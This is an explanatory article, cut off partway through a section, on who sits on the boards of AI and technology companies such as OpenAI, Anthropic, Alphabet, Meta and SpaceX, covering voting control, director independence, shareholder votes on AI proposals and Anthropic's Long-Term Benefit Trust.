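# Who sits on the boards of AI and technology companies, and how boards answer safety concerns

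## What a board does and who sits on the boards of AI companies

A board of directors is the group with the legal authority to direct a company. The directors appoint the chief executive, whom they can also dismiss, and approve the company's largest decisions. They owe the company legal duties. Most directors have another job and meet a few times a year.

The boards of AI companies attract unusual interest, partly because of what the companies say about their own products. When Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, filed to list its shares, it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). People who take such warnings seriously disagree about who should supervise the companies. Some want independent directors who answer to shareholders. Others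 want a body bound to the company's stated mission to choose the directors. A third group wants seats for academics, civil society groups and employees, and a fourth expects little from any board and would rely on outside oversight. Comparing these views requires knowing what a board seat involves, and much of the confusion comes from the word "independent".

### What directors decide and how they get their seats

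Directors supervise the managers who run a company day to day. At SpaceX, the rocket company that took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, the board oversees risk, while management has "direct responsibility for management and assessment of risks", according to the *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that SpaceX prepared for its stock market listing. Board work takes a modest amount of time but can involve very large decisions. The board of Alphabet, the owner of Google, met eight times in 2025 and took one further decision in writing, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). *Our structure*, published by ChatGPT maker OpenAI, records that the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit parent unanimously approved the terms of the company's October 2025 ownership reorganisation.

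In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors at an annual meeting. All ten of Alphabet's seats come up every year, and shareholders can remove a director with or without cause. Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* require a candidate to win a majority of the voting power present, and all ten sitting directors did so in June 2026, according to Alphabet's *2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2026). Anthropic plans to divide its board into three groups with three-year terms once most of its co-founders have gone, The Standard (2026) reported, so that shareholders vote on about a third of the seats each year. Companies once used staggered terms to block hostile takeovers, since a buyer would need two annual meetings to replace a majority of the board.

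Many technology founders hold super-voting shares, a separate class that carries several votes each, commonly ten. If a founder's shares carry ten votes and everyone else's carry one, the founder needs only one share in eleven, about 9% of the company, to hold half the votes. Mark Zuckerberg has 14% of the economic interest in Meta, the parent of Facebook. By the same arithmetic, he should have 140 votes for every 86 held by other shareholders, or 62%. *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, an investor proposal posted by PRI to end the arrangement, puts his share of the votes at more than 61%. Jay Ritter, a finance professor whose data Lichtenberg cites, found more than one class of stock in 41% of all US stock market listings in 2025, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

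SpaceX's Class B shares carry ten votes each, and their holders also elect 51% of the directors in a separate vote, rounded up, which makes five on a board of eight. The Council of Institutional Investors (2026), an association of pension funds and other large investors, objected in a letter to the company that this right would last as long as any Class B share remained. Musk holds most of the class, and Fortune (2026) reported from the May version of the filing that he had 85% of all votes. Only Class B holders can remove him from the board. According to Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, this is unusual even among founders. Founders with super-voting shares elsewhere may be able to block a dismissal in practice, but the board normally keeps the formal authority to remove a chief executive.

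Boards do much of their work in committees, which are small groups of directors assigned to a particular subject. A written charter from the board sets each committee's powers, so outsiders can learn little about those powers from the committee's name. The usual committees deal with the accounts and auditors, executive pay, and finding candidates for the board. Committees for wider kinds of risk are newer. Alphabet set up its risk and compliance committee in October 2025, and Meta created a risk and strategy committee the same year. OpenAI's nonprofit board has a Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which had two members in October 2026: Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. SpaceX planned just two committees for its listing, one for audit and one for pay and nominations.

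A board observer attends meetings and receives the board's papers but has no vote and generally owes the company none of a director's duties. Investors often ask for an observer seat. Randy Glein, a venture capitalist, became an observer on SpaceX's board in 2009 and a director in February 2026. OpenAI instead gives the role to directors of its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, who observe the for-profit company's board. One is Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. Another is Paul Christiano, who came from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and whose appointment the foundation announced in September 2026.

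### Whose interests directors serve

A director's fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act with care and with loyalty to the company. The loyalty runs to the company and not to whoever nominated the director. Someone whom a founder, a trade union or a charity has put on a board must serve the company there, and may have to vote against the wishes of the people who supplied the seat. In Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, loyalty includes an oversight duty, a good-faith effort to monitor serious risks and respond to warnings. (SpaceX is a Texas corporation.)

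Directors must serve the company, but what that requires depends on its legal form. American courts generally treat the interest of an ordinary corporation as the long-run interest of its shareholders. Its directors can spend money on safety or delay a product, but they must be able to defend the choice as good for shareholders in the long run.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors weigh shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose stated in the company's founding document. Anthropic was founded as one, and its stated purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). OpenAI's for-profit company, OpenAI Group, became a public benefit corporation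 in October 2025.

OpenAI and Anthropic describe this legal form differently. OpenAI stresses that the company "is required to" advance its mission and consider all its stakeholders. Anthropic writes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the form legally permits directors to balance public interests against stockholder value, but does not make them directly accountable to anyone besides stockholders or align their incentives with the public's. Both descriptions can be right, because directors have a duty to balance three things, but the duty does not specify how much weight each gets. Directors who gave safety a great deal of weight and directors who gave it very little could both claim to have done the balancing. Anthropic argued that it therefore needed more than the legal form, and it created a trust that elects a majority of its directors.

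A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe their loyalty to the organisation and its charitable purpose, and state attorneys general enforce that duty. OpenAI spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it could restructure. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, argued beforehand that the change in directors' duties was the central issue. It said the old arrangement explicitly subordinated all commercial interests to the mission, whereas a public benefit corporation would by default have no legally enforceable obligation to put the mission first. Under the final structure, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation with an identically worded mission. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board, where they must balance that mission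 against investors' returns while still owing loyalty to the Foundation's charitable purpose.

### What "independent" means

Stock exchanges require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, meaning directors who have no job at the company and no material tie to it. The board decides which of its members qualify.

SpaceX's filing shows how the independence test works. The board considered each director's shareholdings and dealings with the company, and found five of the eight independent. One was Donald Harrison, an executive at Google, which does business with SpaceX and competes with xAI. The board found that payments between Google and SpaceX had not exceeded the greater of $200,000 or 5% of gross revenues in any of the last three years, so it counted Harrison as independent. The five do not include Antonio Gracias, whose investment firm leases computing equipment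 to an xAI subsidiary under three agreements totaling just over $20 billion. This is presumably the kind of tie the rule is meant to exclude.

Harrison holds one of the five seats that the Class B shareholders fill, as does Luke Nosek, another independent director, who like Musk was a co-founder of PayPal. Musk's votes put both of them on the board. He also has enough votes to decide the other three seats, whose holders the board found independent too. The independence test is narrower than people tend to suppose, because it covers a director's ties to the company and does not consider who chose the director. This may be a defect in the rule, or the rule may only have been meant to keep employees and suppliers from supervising themselves.

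Few listed companies have boards with a majority of insiders. Reuters' *SpaceX IPO filing shows Elon Musk can retain board control* (2026) cites a 2024 study by the National Association of Corporate Directors, which found such majorities at only 3% to 4% of companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares. The absence of an insider majority therefore does little to distinguish a well-supervised AI company from a badly supervised one.

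Some companies can skip even this requirement. Under Nasdaq's rules, a controlled company is one in which a single holder, or a group acting together, has more than half the votes for directors. Such a company doesn't need an independent majority or have to leave pay and nominations to independent directors, but its audit committee must still be wholly independent. SpaceX, whose founder has most of the votes, intended to use some of these exemptions. Anthropic is also a controlled company, because a trust whose trustees hold no financial stake elects most of its board. It has used its exemption to place Daniela Amodei, its president and the sister of its chief executive, on the nominating and governance committee.

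### The boards in 2026

OpenAI listed eight Foundation directors in June 2026. Two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined the boards of both the Foundation and the Group in July, as Dina reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (2026). In September, Christiano joined the Foundation's board only. If nobody has left since June, the Foundation has eleven directors and the Group has nine. Meta's figures come from its *Proxy Statement* (2026), which it sent to shareholders in April.

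| Board | Voting directors | Who elects them | Who holds voting control | Came from a post in research, public service or charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, September 2026 | 11 | The sitting directors | The board itself; there are no shareholders | 4: Christiano, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Kolter, Paul Nakasone |
| OpenAI Group, September 2026 | 9 | The Foundation | The Foundation, over appointments | 2: Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone |
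| Anthropic, October 2026 | The Standard names Daniela Amodei, Reed Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan | The trust elects a majority, the co-founders' special share decides the rest | The trust, over most seats; the seven co-founders, with 50.1% of votes on most other matters | None of these four |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | 10 | Class A and Class B shareholders together | Class B shareholders, with 58.83% of votes | 2: Frances Arnold, John Hennessy |
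| Meta, April 2026 | 12 nominees | All shareholders | Zuckerberg, with over 61% of votes | 1: John Arnold |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI, June 2026 | 8 at listing | Class B shareholders elect 5, all voting shareholders elect 3 | Musk, with 85% of votes before the listing | 0 |

The Alphabet percentage is the figure the company gave buyers in a 2026 share offering. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the Class B shares. A third class, Class C, normally has no vote.

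The numbers in the last column depend on which past jobs count. They include Kolter and Frances Arnold, who are working academics; Hennessy, a former president of Stanford University; Nakasone, a retired general; Desmond-Hellmann, who used to run the Gates Foundation; and John Arnold, who runs a philanthropy. Counting any earlier post would add Roger Ferguson, vice chairman of the Federal Reserve until 2006, at Alphabet; Liddell at Anthropic; and Robert Kimmitt, a former deputy secretary of the US Treasury, at Meta. Even on this looser count, most members of each board come from business and investment, except perhaps at Anthropic, where four names are too few to judge by.

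Nobody in the table holds a seat because a university, a civil society organisation, a government or the company's workforce sent them. Frances Arnold, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, sits on Alphabet's board because Alphabet nominated her and its shareholders agreed. She does not formally represent the scientific community there, though she may be an excellent supervisor of an AI company.

Of the boards in the table, the OpenAI Foundation's has the largest share of directors from outside business, but the two who know most about AI safety, Kolter and Christiano, are the only two who cannot vote at OpenAI Group, where commercial decisions are made. The Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors, and on the figures above, nine of the Foundation's own eleven directors are among them. OpenAI says the overlap is meant to avoid fragmented governance. Microsoft held roughly 27% of the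 Group when the restructuring closed, slightly more than the Foundation's 26%, but its stake did not let it appoint any directors. Not For Private Gain reads the final terms as giving the Foundation the sole right to hire the Group's directors but a "non-exclusive" right to fire them, which implies that someone else can fire them too.

### Four questions to put to any seat

Four questions help in judging how well someone with a board seat can act as a check on a company: who selects that person, whether they vote, what information they receive, and who can remove them. These questions apply equally to ordinary directors, observers, professors and employee representatives, and they are more useful than titles and biographies, which are a poor guide.

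Meta is a convenient test because it looks well supervised at first sight. As a controlled company, it does not have to have a majority of independent directors, but its *Corporate Governance Guidelines* commit it to one, and eleven of the twelve board nominees in April 2026 counted as independent. The exception was Zuckerberg, who is both chairman and chief executive.

Meta's shareholders elect its directors, and Zuckerberg can settle any election because he holds more than 61% of the votes. *Meta AGM Results*, a newsletter account of the May 2026 meeting, estimates the other shareholders' support for each nominee by subtracting his roughly 3.4 billion votes from the totals, assuming he backed every nominee. John Arnold received 96.8% of the remaining votes, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen 87%, and Peggy Alford, who chaired the committee responsible for pay and nominations, 56.3%.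 A proposal about the super-voting shares failed with 26.5% of the vote. Other shareholders held at most 39% of the votes, so if Zuckerberg voted against the proposal, at least two thirds of the other votes were in favor.

All twelve of Meta's directors vote, including Zuckerberg, and the other eleven could outvote him on any motion that came before the board. In principle, that includes a motion to replace him as chief executive.

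The third is harder to judge from outside. Kimmitt, as lead independent director, told shareholders that the board had overseen Meta's AI strategy, its spending on computing infrastructure and its work on the safety of young users, and that directors had "engaged actively with management". Much of what directors learn this way must come from managers who report to Zuckerberg, who also chairs the board. At Alphabet, by contrast, the chair, Hennessy, is independent and draws up the agenda, and the independent directors hold their own session at every quarterly meeting. The company's audit committee also oversees a confidential channel for employees, though it is for complaints about accounting and auditing.

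Each of Meta's directors serves until the next annual meeting, when Zuckerberg can vote for somebody else. The eleven independent directors can overrule him in a board vote, but he can replace them all within a year, and they know this when they vote. This does not prove that they would give way, because directors have reputations and legal duties of their own, and some are rich enough not to care about keeping the seat. Adding more independent directors, however, would not change his power to choose and replace them.

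## The case for independent directors answerable to shareholders

Investors who object to boards like Meta's usually want every share to carry one vote, so that shareholders as a group can replace directors who serve them badly. Managers would then answer to the directors, and the directors to the shareholders. Many investors and commentators also want nearly all the directors to be independent, and they regard equal voting rights combined with such a board as the normal way to run a listed company.

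The main argument for accountability to shareholders alone is that it makes bad decisions harder to excuse. A chief executive who has to please shareholders, employees and the public can usually point to some group that gained from a bad decision. One who answers only to shareholders has to explain the share price and the accounts, which anyone can look at. Directors need experience to judge the explanation, so companies recruit people who have run large organisations. An audit committee of independent directors can question the auditors without the chief executive in the room, and a risk committee can do the same with the staff responsible for security or safety.

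An AI company that causes a serious accident can expect lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, all of which cost its shareholders money. Directors who look after the long-run value of the shares should therefore spend a good deal on safety, even if shareholders don't care about safety for its own sake.

Directors also have personal reasons to serve shareholders. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, the Harvard legal scholars Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) found that shares made up 56% of outside directors' average pay at twenty large American companies. They cite research by Yonca Ertimur and colleagues, who found that directors were a fifth less likely to lose their seats if they carried out proposals that had won a majority of shareholders' votes. They also cite an estimate that a proxy fight, in which a dissident investor puts up its own candidates for the board, costs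 the median sitting director between $1.3 million and $2.9 million in income.

Most of these pressures weaken when a founder controls the votes, as Zuckerberg does at Meta. The full shareholder view would require founders to give up their super-voting shares, which the founders of Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX have not done.

### Bebchuk and Tallarita on serving everyone

Under stakeholder governance, directors are meant to weigh the interests of employees, customers, suppliers, communities and the environment alongside those of shareholders. Critics sometimes object that directors who must serve everyone are not accountable to anyone. Bebchuk and Tallarita, who themselves want stronger protection for stakeholders, make a more careful version of this argument.

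Bebchuk and Tallarita distinguish two versions of stakeholder governance. In the first, directors treat stakeholders well because doing so makes shareholders richer in the long run. A sensible board would already do this. In the second, directors value stakeholders' welfare for its own sake and sometimes accept lower returns. Only the second version could change a decision, but its supporters rarely say who counts as a stakeholder or how much one group should lose for another's gain. They leave these judgments to directors, whose pay and prospects of re-election depend on shareholders and, to some extent, on the chief executive. Bebchuk and Tallarita therefore expect directors to give other groups nothing beyond what helps shareholders.

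The extra freedom that stakeholder governance gives directors can also protect them from criticism. As usually proposed, it does not let employees or customers vote on directors or sue them, so shareholders lose some control over the board without any other group gaining it. Martin Lipton, a prominent takeover lawyer, argued decades ago that directors could reject a takeover bid out of concern for employees and the local community. That concern may be sincere, but it can also help directors justify keeping their own jobs.

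In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, promised to "deliver value" to all stakeholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita surveyed the companies involved and found that most chief executives had signed without asking their boards for approval. This suggests that the signatories did not expect to run their companies very differently.

Supporters of accountability to shareholders draw their main evidence from states whose laws let directors consider groups other than shareholders when selling a company. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2020) examined 105 sales of public companies to private equity firms in 18 such states between 2000 and 2019. Employees had a lot to lose, because private equity firms have strong incentives to raise returns and often do so by cutting staff. In 95% of the sales, the company's leaders negotiated no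 limit on the buyer's freedom to fire employees. In the rest, employees had no power to enforce the limits. The same leaders obtained sizable premiums for shareholders and often secured payments or continued employment for themselves.

This is strong evidence about company sales but weaker evidence about safety decisions. In a buyout, shareholders take their cash and leave, as do many of the directors. A board deciding whether to delay an AI model will still have to deal with the employees, customers and regulators it affects. The state laws also only allowed directors to consider groups other than shareholders, whereas a public benefit corporation's directors must balance those groups' interests with shareholders' interests.

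Bebchuk and Tallarita doubt that this duty would help much. They argue that stakeholders should not expect material benefits just because a company writes a social purpose into its documents, since shareholders still elect the directors. This argument applies less directly to OpenAI and Anthropic, where other bodies choose all or most of the directors.

They are also skeptical of letting each group elect directors. Somebody would have to decide how many seats customers get compared with suppliers, and how a large and changing body of customers would vote. Directors from one group could lose every vote to the others, or the board could deadlock. These problems are worse for customers and the general public than for employees, who can at least be identified from a payroll.

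### How listed companies oversee AI

Nearly half of the boards in the Fortune 100, the hundred largest American companies by revenue, have assigned AI oversight to a specific committee, such as audit or governance, according to *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026), a February newsletter from the law firm Latham & Watkins. Nearly 75% of S&P 500 companies list AI as a material risk, commonly citing cybersecurity, intellectual property, bias and inaccurate output. Most of these companies use AI but do not develop frontier models, so their arrangements provide little evidence about how a board should supervise a company that does.

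A committee also needs information. *AI in the Boardroom* (Bafus, Bell and Grasso, 2026), a guide from the law firm Fenwick & West, points out that directors depend almost entirely on management for the information they use to evaluate a company. It recommends regular reports to the board, a named person responsible for each AI system, and channels through which employees can challenge decisions made with AI. It also suggests that directors use AI tools to analyse board papers. Such a tool might reveal a gap in the papers, but it could not show a failed safety test that managers had left out.

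Large funds own shares in thousands of companies and cannot study every ballot closely, so many buy voting advice from two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis. These proxy advisers have generally reinforced the view that directors should answer to shareholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita found that both firms' 2019 guidelines favored paying directors partly in shares, and that neither firm's pay guidelines mentioned stakeholder welfare. The advice may strongly influence votes. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) reports that vote results in the first half of 2026 differed sharply depending on what ISS had recommended, although investors may simply have agreed with ISS.

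Glass Lewis is cautious about telling boards how to organise AI oversight. Its *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) says that investors increasingly expect directors to oversee AI, but hesitate to overrule a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and offers a sensible solution. It also mentions a concern that audit committees have taken on too many new kinds of risk. Latham & Watkins reports that some large investors are testing their own AI tools for deciding how to vote, which could make proxy advisers such as Glass Lewis less important.

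### Whether independent directors improve a company

OpenAI recently recruited the kind of directors that stock market investors tend to like. When the OpenAI Foundation announced the appointments of Vélez and Vince in July 2026, it praised their record of combining innovation with "disciplined governance". Vélez founded Nubank in 2013, and the bank now has more than 135 million customers. Vince spent 26 years at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, where his roles included chief risk officer and treasurer. The foundation did not connect the appointments with a stock market listing, but Dina did, citing a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was considering one as soon as 2027. The connection seems plausible, because a listed company needs independent directors who can supervise its accounts.

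Vince has probably supervised more risk than almost anyone on an AI company's board, but it was mostly financial risk. A bank's risk officer can consult long records of defaults and market crashes, while frontier AI has no comparable record. OpenAI seems to have wanted expertise in AI risk as well. Two months later it appointed Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on aligning AI with human interests. He was to join the Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

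Researchers have struggled to show that independent directors make companies more successful. *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black, 1998) challenged the common belief that a board should consist almost entirely of independent directors. In a large sample of American public companies, it found no correlation between board independence and long-term performance. If anything, companies with overwhelmingly independent boards did worse.

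A lack of correlation between board independence and company performance is hard to interpret, because companies choose their own boards. If each company chooses the board that suits it, companies with independent boards need not perform better on average, even if independence helps the companies that choose it. Companies may also add independent directors because they are struggling, which would make those directors look harmful.

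After the energy company Enron collapsed, reforms forced many boards to become more independent, which let researchers study companies that had not chosen the change. In some of the later results, greater independence was associated with better operating performance from 2003 to 2007, whereas the relationship had been negative before 2002. But clean evidence on the requirement's average effect was still "limited and contested", according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017). One difficulty is that some companies met the requirement without replacing anybody, because the new definition counted existing directors as independent.

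These studies also measure how well companies do for their shareholders. A board could raise profits while ignoring its safety staff, and one that held back a dangerous product might do worse than its competitors for years. The research therefore gives little reason to think that adding independent directors would make an AI company more or less safe.

### How shareholders vote on AI

Shareholders of American companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. These votes are usually advisory, so directors can ignore the result, though research suggests that directors who ignore a majority are more likely to lose their seats. If shareholders wanted boards to supervise AI more closely, a proposal would be an easy way to tell them.

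Shareholders have shown limited interest in AI proposals. Those at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta received an average of 21.4% of the vote in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. For comparison, Fenwick's *2025 Proxy Results* (2025) puts average support for shareholder proposals on all subjects at 18.0% in 2025 among Silicon Valley's 150 largest public companies. UAO Research (2026) reports that support for AI proposals that year at Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Lyft and Meta ranged from single digits to the low teens. This evidently leaves out a proposal at Amazon about AI and climate goals, which got 20.1%.

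Average support fell partly because the mix of proposals changed. Proposals that returned in 2026 received about as much support as before. Support for a report on the data used to train AI went from 12.3% to 12.2% at Alphabet and from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta, while support for the climate proposal at Amazon fell from 20.1% to 18.4%.

Founders' votes make these numbers hard to interpret, so the table gives the 2026 results with estimates of how the other shareholders voted. The Alphabet figures come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the official results that assumes every Class B share voted with the board.

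| Company | What the proposal asked for | Support | Estimated support among other shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | A report on oversight of data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet | A report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet | A report on meeting climate goals despite the energy demands of AI | 7.3% | 22.6% |
| Alphabet | Responsibility for AI in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
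| Alphabet | A report on water use in AI development | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Meta | A report on oversight of data used to train AI | 10.2% | At least 26% |
| Meta | A report on meeting climate goals despite the energy demands of AI | 6.9% | At least 17% |
| Amazon | A report on meeting climate goals despite the energy demands of AI | 18.4% | No super-voting shares |
| Amazon | An advisory council on AI focused on workers | 0.001% | No super-voting shares |

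The proposal about the audit committee's charter shows how the estimate works. Shareholders cast 12,370.4 million votes on it, including abstentions, and 461 million were in favor, or 3.7%. Class B shares carry 8,357.8 million votes. If all of these went against the proposal, the other shareholders cast the remaining 4,012.6 million votes:

461 ÷ (12,370.4 − 8,357.8) = 461 ÷ 4,012.6 = 11.5%

Page and Brin do not own all the Class B shares, but together they hold 52.7% of Alphabet's total votes, or about 7,474 million. Excluding only their votes puts support for the proposal at 9.4%. On either calculation, a large majority of the other votes opposed the proposal or abstained.

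The Meta estimates assume that Zuckerberg voted against both proposals. Other shareholders had at most 39.2% of the votes, so the 10.2% support for the proposal on training data equals 26% of their votes, or more if some of them did not vote. Support at Amazon was only 0.001%, so hardly anyone can have had a chance to vote for the proposal, perhaps because someone raised it at the meeting itself.

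Outside shareholders can oppose a board. By the same method, 95.9% of them supported equal votes for all Alphabet shares, and just 53.8% backed Hennessy, the independent chair. Only 40.7% approved of the company's executive pay, and they will not vote on it again until 2029. They apparently felt much more strongly about their own rights and about pay than about how the board should supervise AI.

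Shareholders can vote against a proposal and still support its aim. Alphabet's board argued that it already had enough technical knowledge and a new risk and compliance committee, so a shareholder could reasonably have thought the change to the charter unnecessary. Companies also sometimes act before a vote. Latham & Watkins write that several AI proposals led companies to promise stronger oversight, even though support for the proposals was modest. It is hard to know which of these companies would have acted anyway.

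Shareholders also need to get their proposals onto the ballot. Companies used to ask staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, whether they could leave a proposal out. The staff largely withdrew from this process for 2026 (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *The 2026 Proxy Season*, 2026). In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals. The staff agreed on five, and four others went to a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none of them went to a vote, according to Glass Lewis.

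### Harm to people who own no shares

The proposals that reached a vote tended to appeal to shareholders' interests. In PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, investors who wanted AI added to an Alphabet committee's charter argued that better governance would reduce the eventual cost of fixing problems. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Andrea Ranger of Trillium Asset Management, which backed the climate proposals, asked for a strategy that would preserve both climate goals and "leadership in the AI economy". These are sensible arguments to put to investors, but they cover only harm that eventually costs the company money.

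Much of the harm from a serious AI accident could fall on people who own no shares in the company. Suppose that releasing a model would earn a company $2 billion, with a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $5 billion, so the release is bad for society as a whole. But if the company is worth $100 billion, its shareholders cannot lose more than that, so their expected loss is at most $1 billion. They would still expect to profit from the release, even if the law makes the company pay all the damages it can afford.

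Bebchuk and Tallarita would agree that this is a problem, but they want governments rather than directors to protect outsiders, through laws, regulations and taxes such as a carbon tax. Once harming others becomes expensive, directors who serve shareholders have a reason to avoid it. Bebchuk and Tallarita also worry that people who trust boards to protect the public will push less for such laws.

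The reply works well for ordinary harms like pollution, because a government can charge the company as the damage occurs. It is harder to apply to a rare catastrophe that would bankrupt the company, because a fine or lawsuit afterward could not recover most of the money owed. Regulators would have to act beforehand, for instance by requiring insurance or forbidding a release until the company met certain safety standards. Without such rules, directors who faithfully served the shareholders in the example would approve the release.

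A pension fund that owns a little of almost every company would lose money on its other holdings if an AI company damaged the wider economy, so it might prefer more caution than a founder with most of his wealth in one company. Funds like this own a substantial share of Alphabet and Meta. Yet even excluding insiders' votes, none of the AI proposals at Alphabet in 2026 came close to a majority.

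## The case for directors chosen by a body bound to the mission

A board elected by shareholders has little reason to turn down a release that is profitable for them and dangerous for everyone else. One remedy is to have a separate body with a public mission choose the directors, as Anthropic and OpenAI have each done. Supporters think directors will give up profit for safety only if the people who can replace them have nothing to gain from it.

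### Why the selector's finances matter

Anthropic made this argument in 2023, when it announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust. It began with externalities, the costs or benefits of a transaction that fall on people who took no part in it. Customers, employees and suppliers can bargain with a company over prices and terms, but the general public has no contract with an AI company and cannot charge it for the risks it creates. Anthropic expected AI to have unusually large externalities, including threats to humanity, and thought that laws had not yet caught up.

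Under company law, only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, even in a public benefit corporation. Anthropic therefore wanted a different kind of shareholder, with power over who sits on the board but no financial interest in the company.

In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press story, UC Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis used Elon Musk's bid for Twitter to explain what being a public benefit corporation can do by itself. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum, but he offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth that refusing would have breached their duties. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other factors. They would still have had to explain the lost money to the shareholders who elected them, a problem Anthropic wanted its trust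 to solve.

The earlier example of a release that would earn $2 billion but cause $5 billion of expected damage to other people shows how a trust might help. A trustee without shares gains nothing from the release and has a duty to consider the damage. If the trustees choose directors who think the same way, the board should refuse the release.

Bebchuk and Tallarita's work gives this argument some support, although they are skeptical of stakeholder governance. They expect directors to serve whoever controls their seats and pay, so letting a body with different interests fill the seats should change how directors behave.

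But trustees with no financial stake in the company may still lack the knowledge to choose good directors, and they lose little if they neglect the job. The directors they choose may own shares themselves.

Directors loyal to a mission may still not be cautious. Anthropic argues that its safety research depends on building frontier models, and that commercial success helps pay for them. A director could sincerely believe that releasing a model quickly serves the mission. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's listing documents that it would not slow AI development on its own. He also thought the documents played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor quoted in La Nación, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

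### How Anthropic designed its trust

Anthropic's first investment documents, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would begin electing directors in 2023. In the meantime, the company and its lawyers looked for weaknesses in the design and turned the committee into a trust.

Most trusts exist to benefit particular people, who can take the trustees to court. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which exists to pursue a stated aim, here the same as the company's. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic balances its shareholders' financial interests with its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Members of the public are not beneficiaries, so they would probably struggle to sue trustees who neglected this duty.

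The trust holds Anthropic's Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove some of the directors. Anthropic planned to increase the number of directors the trust elects over time and as the company raised money, and promised that they would be a majority of the board within four years. It phased in this power because it thought a young company works best with simple governance, and because it wanted time to correct mistakes. It also gave its newer investors their own board seat.

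Anthropic must notify the trust before taking certain major actions. These include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong. The trustees cannot veto the transfer, so they would have to persuade or replace directors to stop it. Anthropic did not expect them to intervene in ordinary business decisions. It wanted them to focus on extreme events, for instance by making sure the company's leaders had reasons to check future models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market.

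Anthropic's board chose the original five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so investors, managers and the public can't vote them out. If a simple majority is enough, three trustees can decide who joins or stays on the trust and who fills most of the seats on Anthropic's board. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement by early October 2026, and loops pointed out that it might contain further rules about choosing trustees. A voting agreement, also unpublished, could conceivably restrict the trust's choice of directors.

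### Who the trustees are

The original trustees were Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND; Kanika Bahl, of the charity Evidence Action; Neil Buddy Shah, of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Zach Robinson, of the charity Effective Ventures US; and Paul Christiano, who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Shah chaired the trust in October 2026, according to The Standard.

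Later trustees have mostly come from public service and research. Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined in 2025, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined in January 2026. Anthropic has also announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

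Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Unlike Christiano, none of the later trustees made their name in AI alignment. But trustees choose directors and do not evaluate models, so experience of running institutions may be what they need most. Someone like Bernanke, whose reputation doesn't depend on Anthropic, can also risk annoying its founders. However, if the trustees had to decide whether their directors had been right to accept managers' assurances about a model, they would need technical advice from people who did not work for those managers.

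### Four seats and three directors

Under the 2021 plan, the trust was expected to choose its first director in 2023, but Jay Kreps, a software executive, did not take up a trust seat until 2024. He resigned in May 2026, and loops reported on 7 October that the trust had not replaced him.

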